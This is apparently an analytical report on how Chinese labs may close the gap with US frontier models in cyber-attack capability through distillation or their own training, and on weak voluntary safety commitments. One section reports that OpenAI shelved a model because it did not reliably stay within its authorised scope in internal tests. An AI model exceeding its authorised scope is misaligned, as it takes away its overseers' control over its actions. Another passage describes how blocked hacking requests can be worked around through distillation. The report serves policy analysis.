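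OpenAI, another leading lab, was the first to undercut Anthropic's restraint. It released GPT-5.5 the same month, and UK AISI counts GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview among the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing. OpenAI can't have built GPT-5.5 by distilling a model that Anthropic had only just announced. The two labs evidently reached similar abilities separately, and no control on distillation would have prevented that.

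Followers have taken longer to catch up in dangerous cyber capabilities than in some other skills. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) cites the release of Kimi K3 ten weeks later as a sign of how quickly an American lead can shrink. But K3 rivalled the American models mostly on tests of other skills. In UK AISI and CAISI's tests of building attacks, it scored less than half as much as the leading American models.

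GLM-5.3 is a better test of Amodei's estimate. It came out in August, four months after Mythos, and nearly matched it in Anthropic's tests, sooner than Amodei's estimate implied. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that Andrew Strait of UK AISI warned in June that open models might soon have abilities like those of Mythos, and that he put the lag at five to seven months. Epoch's broader hacking index supports the longer estimates, because a lag of six to seven months would put GLM-5.3 level with the models of early 2026, before Mythos.

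Defenders with access to Mythos therefore had at least four months before anyone could download a model that scored close to it on that test. The restriction may have lengthened this period by keeping followers from training on Mythos's outputs, but nobody knows how quickly they would have copied Mythos if Anthropic had sold access to everyone.

It is also unclear whether Zhipu reached this level by copying other models. Anthropic says it did. If so, the teachers were probably generally available models, since Mythos had so few customers. But Zhipu's model could also have learned much of the skill without a teacher, through reinforcement learning, which suits this task because a computer can automatically check whether an attack works. Similar scores on ExploitBench are consistent with both explanations.

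### What Kimi K3's weakness suggests

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* proposes that distillation explains why K3 did well on general tests but badly at hacking. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so a dataset of Claude's answers would contain plenty of programming but few exploits.

This is the news site's own inference. A simpler explanation is that Moonshot may not have trained K3 much on hacking, which few of its customers need. The results from GLM-5.3 also show that blocking attack requests doesn't keep the skill from followers for long, whether they develop it themselves or build it up from ordinary programming answers.

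The idea suggests a way to look for copying. A follower that relies on distillation should be closest to the leading labs in skills those labs sell without restriction, and furthest behind in skills they block or keep internal. A follower that does its own research should show less of this pattern. K3 fits the first description, but one model is too little evidence. Researchers would need to compare several followers across many skills, including some that the leading labs have no reason to restrict.

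### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI shelved the planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). Followers can't distil a model that OpenAI doesn't sell, so any capabilities GPT-6.1 has beyond the earlier GPT-6 Astra should be out of their reach for now.

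The decision restricted only the release of GPT-6.1. OpenAI could still use the model to produce training data for a later one, which followers could then distil. Followers could also keep learning from GPT-6 Astra and other labs' models, so a delay of a few months might have no visible effect on them. To detect an effect, researchers would have to check whether followers' progress slowed after they had caught up with the models on sale.

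OpenAI also held GPT-6.1 back because of how the model itself behaved, whereas Anthropic restricted Mythos because of what people might do with it. If a follower trained its own model with similar abilities, without any distillation, that model might exceed its instructions in the same way, and the follower might not test for this before releasing it. OpenAI's restraint would then not have prevented the release of a model with the same problem.

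### What the followers have promised

Leaks would matter less if followers showed restraint of their own, and some of the accused companies have promised to. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and publish safety frameworks. They also agreed, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text in an AI policy database, lists Zhipu among the signatories. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and the other accused Chinese companies are not among the original 16. The British government added names in February 2025, including MiniMax and other Chinese companies, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2025).

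In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed separate voluntary commitments organised by China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. These commitments mainly concern safety testing, data security and transparency.

Neither set of promises is legally binding. Distillation is not among the main subjects of the Chinese commitments, and the Seoul text doesn't mention it. The closest Seoul promise is that signatories will protect their own unreleased weights, so Zhipu could keep all its Seoul promises while training on Claude's answers.

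Zhipu's release of GLM-5.3 doesn't clearly break those promises either, because each company sets its own thresholds. But the signatories also agreed to consider how well their safeguards work. Anyone can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, so an honest assessment of GLM-5.3 would have had to treat it as unprotected.

The Chinese government doesn't seem to be asking followers to hold back. In July 2026, the same week Moonshot released K3, Xi Jinping publicly committed China to open-source AI. Lambert thinks the simplest explanation is that Chinese officials see no meaningful risk in current models.

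The latest American pledge doesn't address the leak either. On 29 September 2026, executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They promised internal controls, a team to check them, outside auditors and oversight by a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The four commitments quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* contain nothing about distillation, and none of the accused Chinese companies signed the accord.

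The White House has a voluntary scheme for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed frontier models. It doesn't yet cover open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. American officials could therefore spend weeks reviewing a model that its developer can still withdraw, while a follower releases the weights of a similar one without review.
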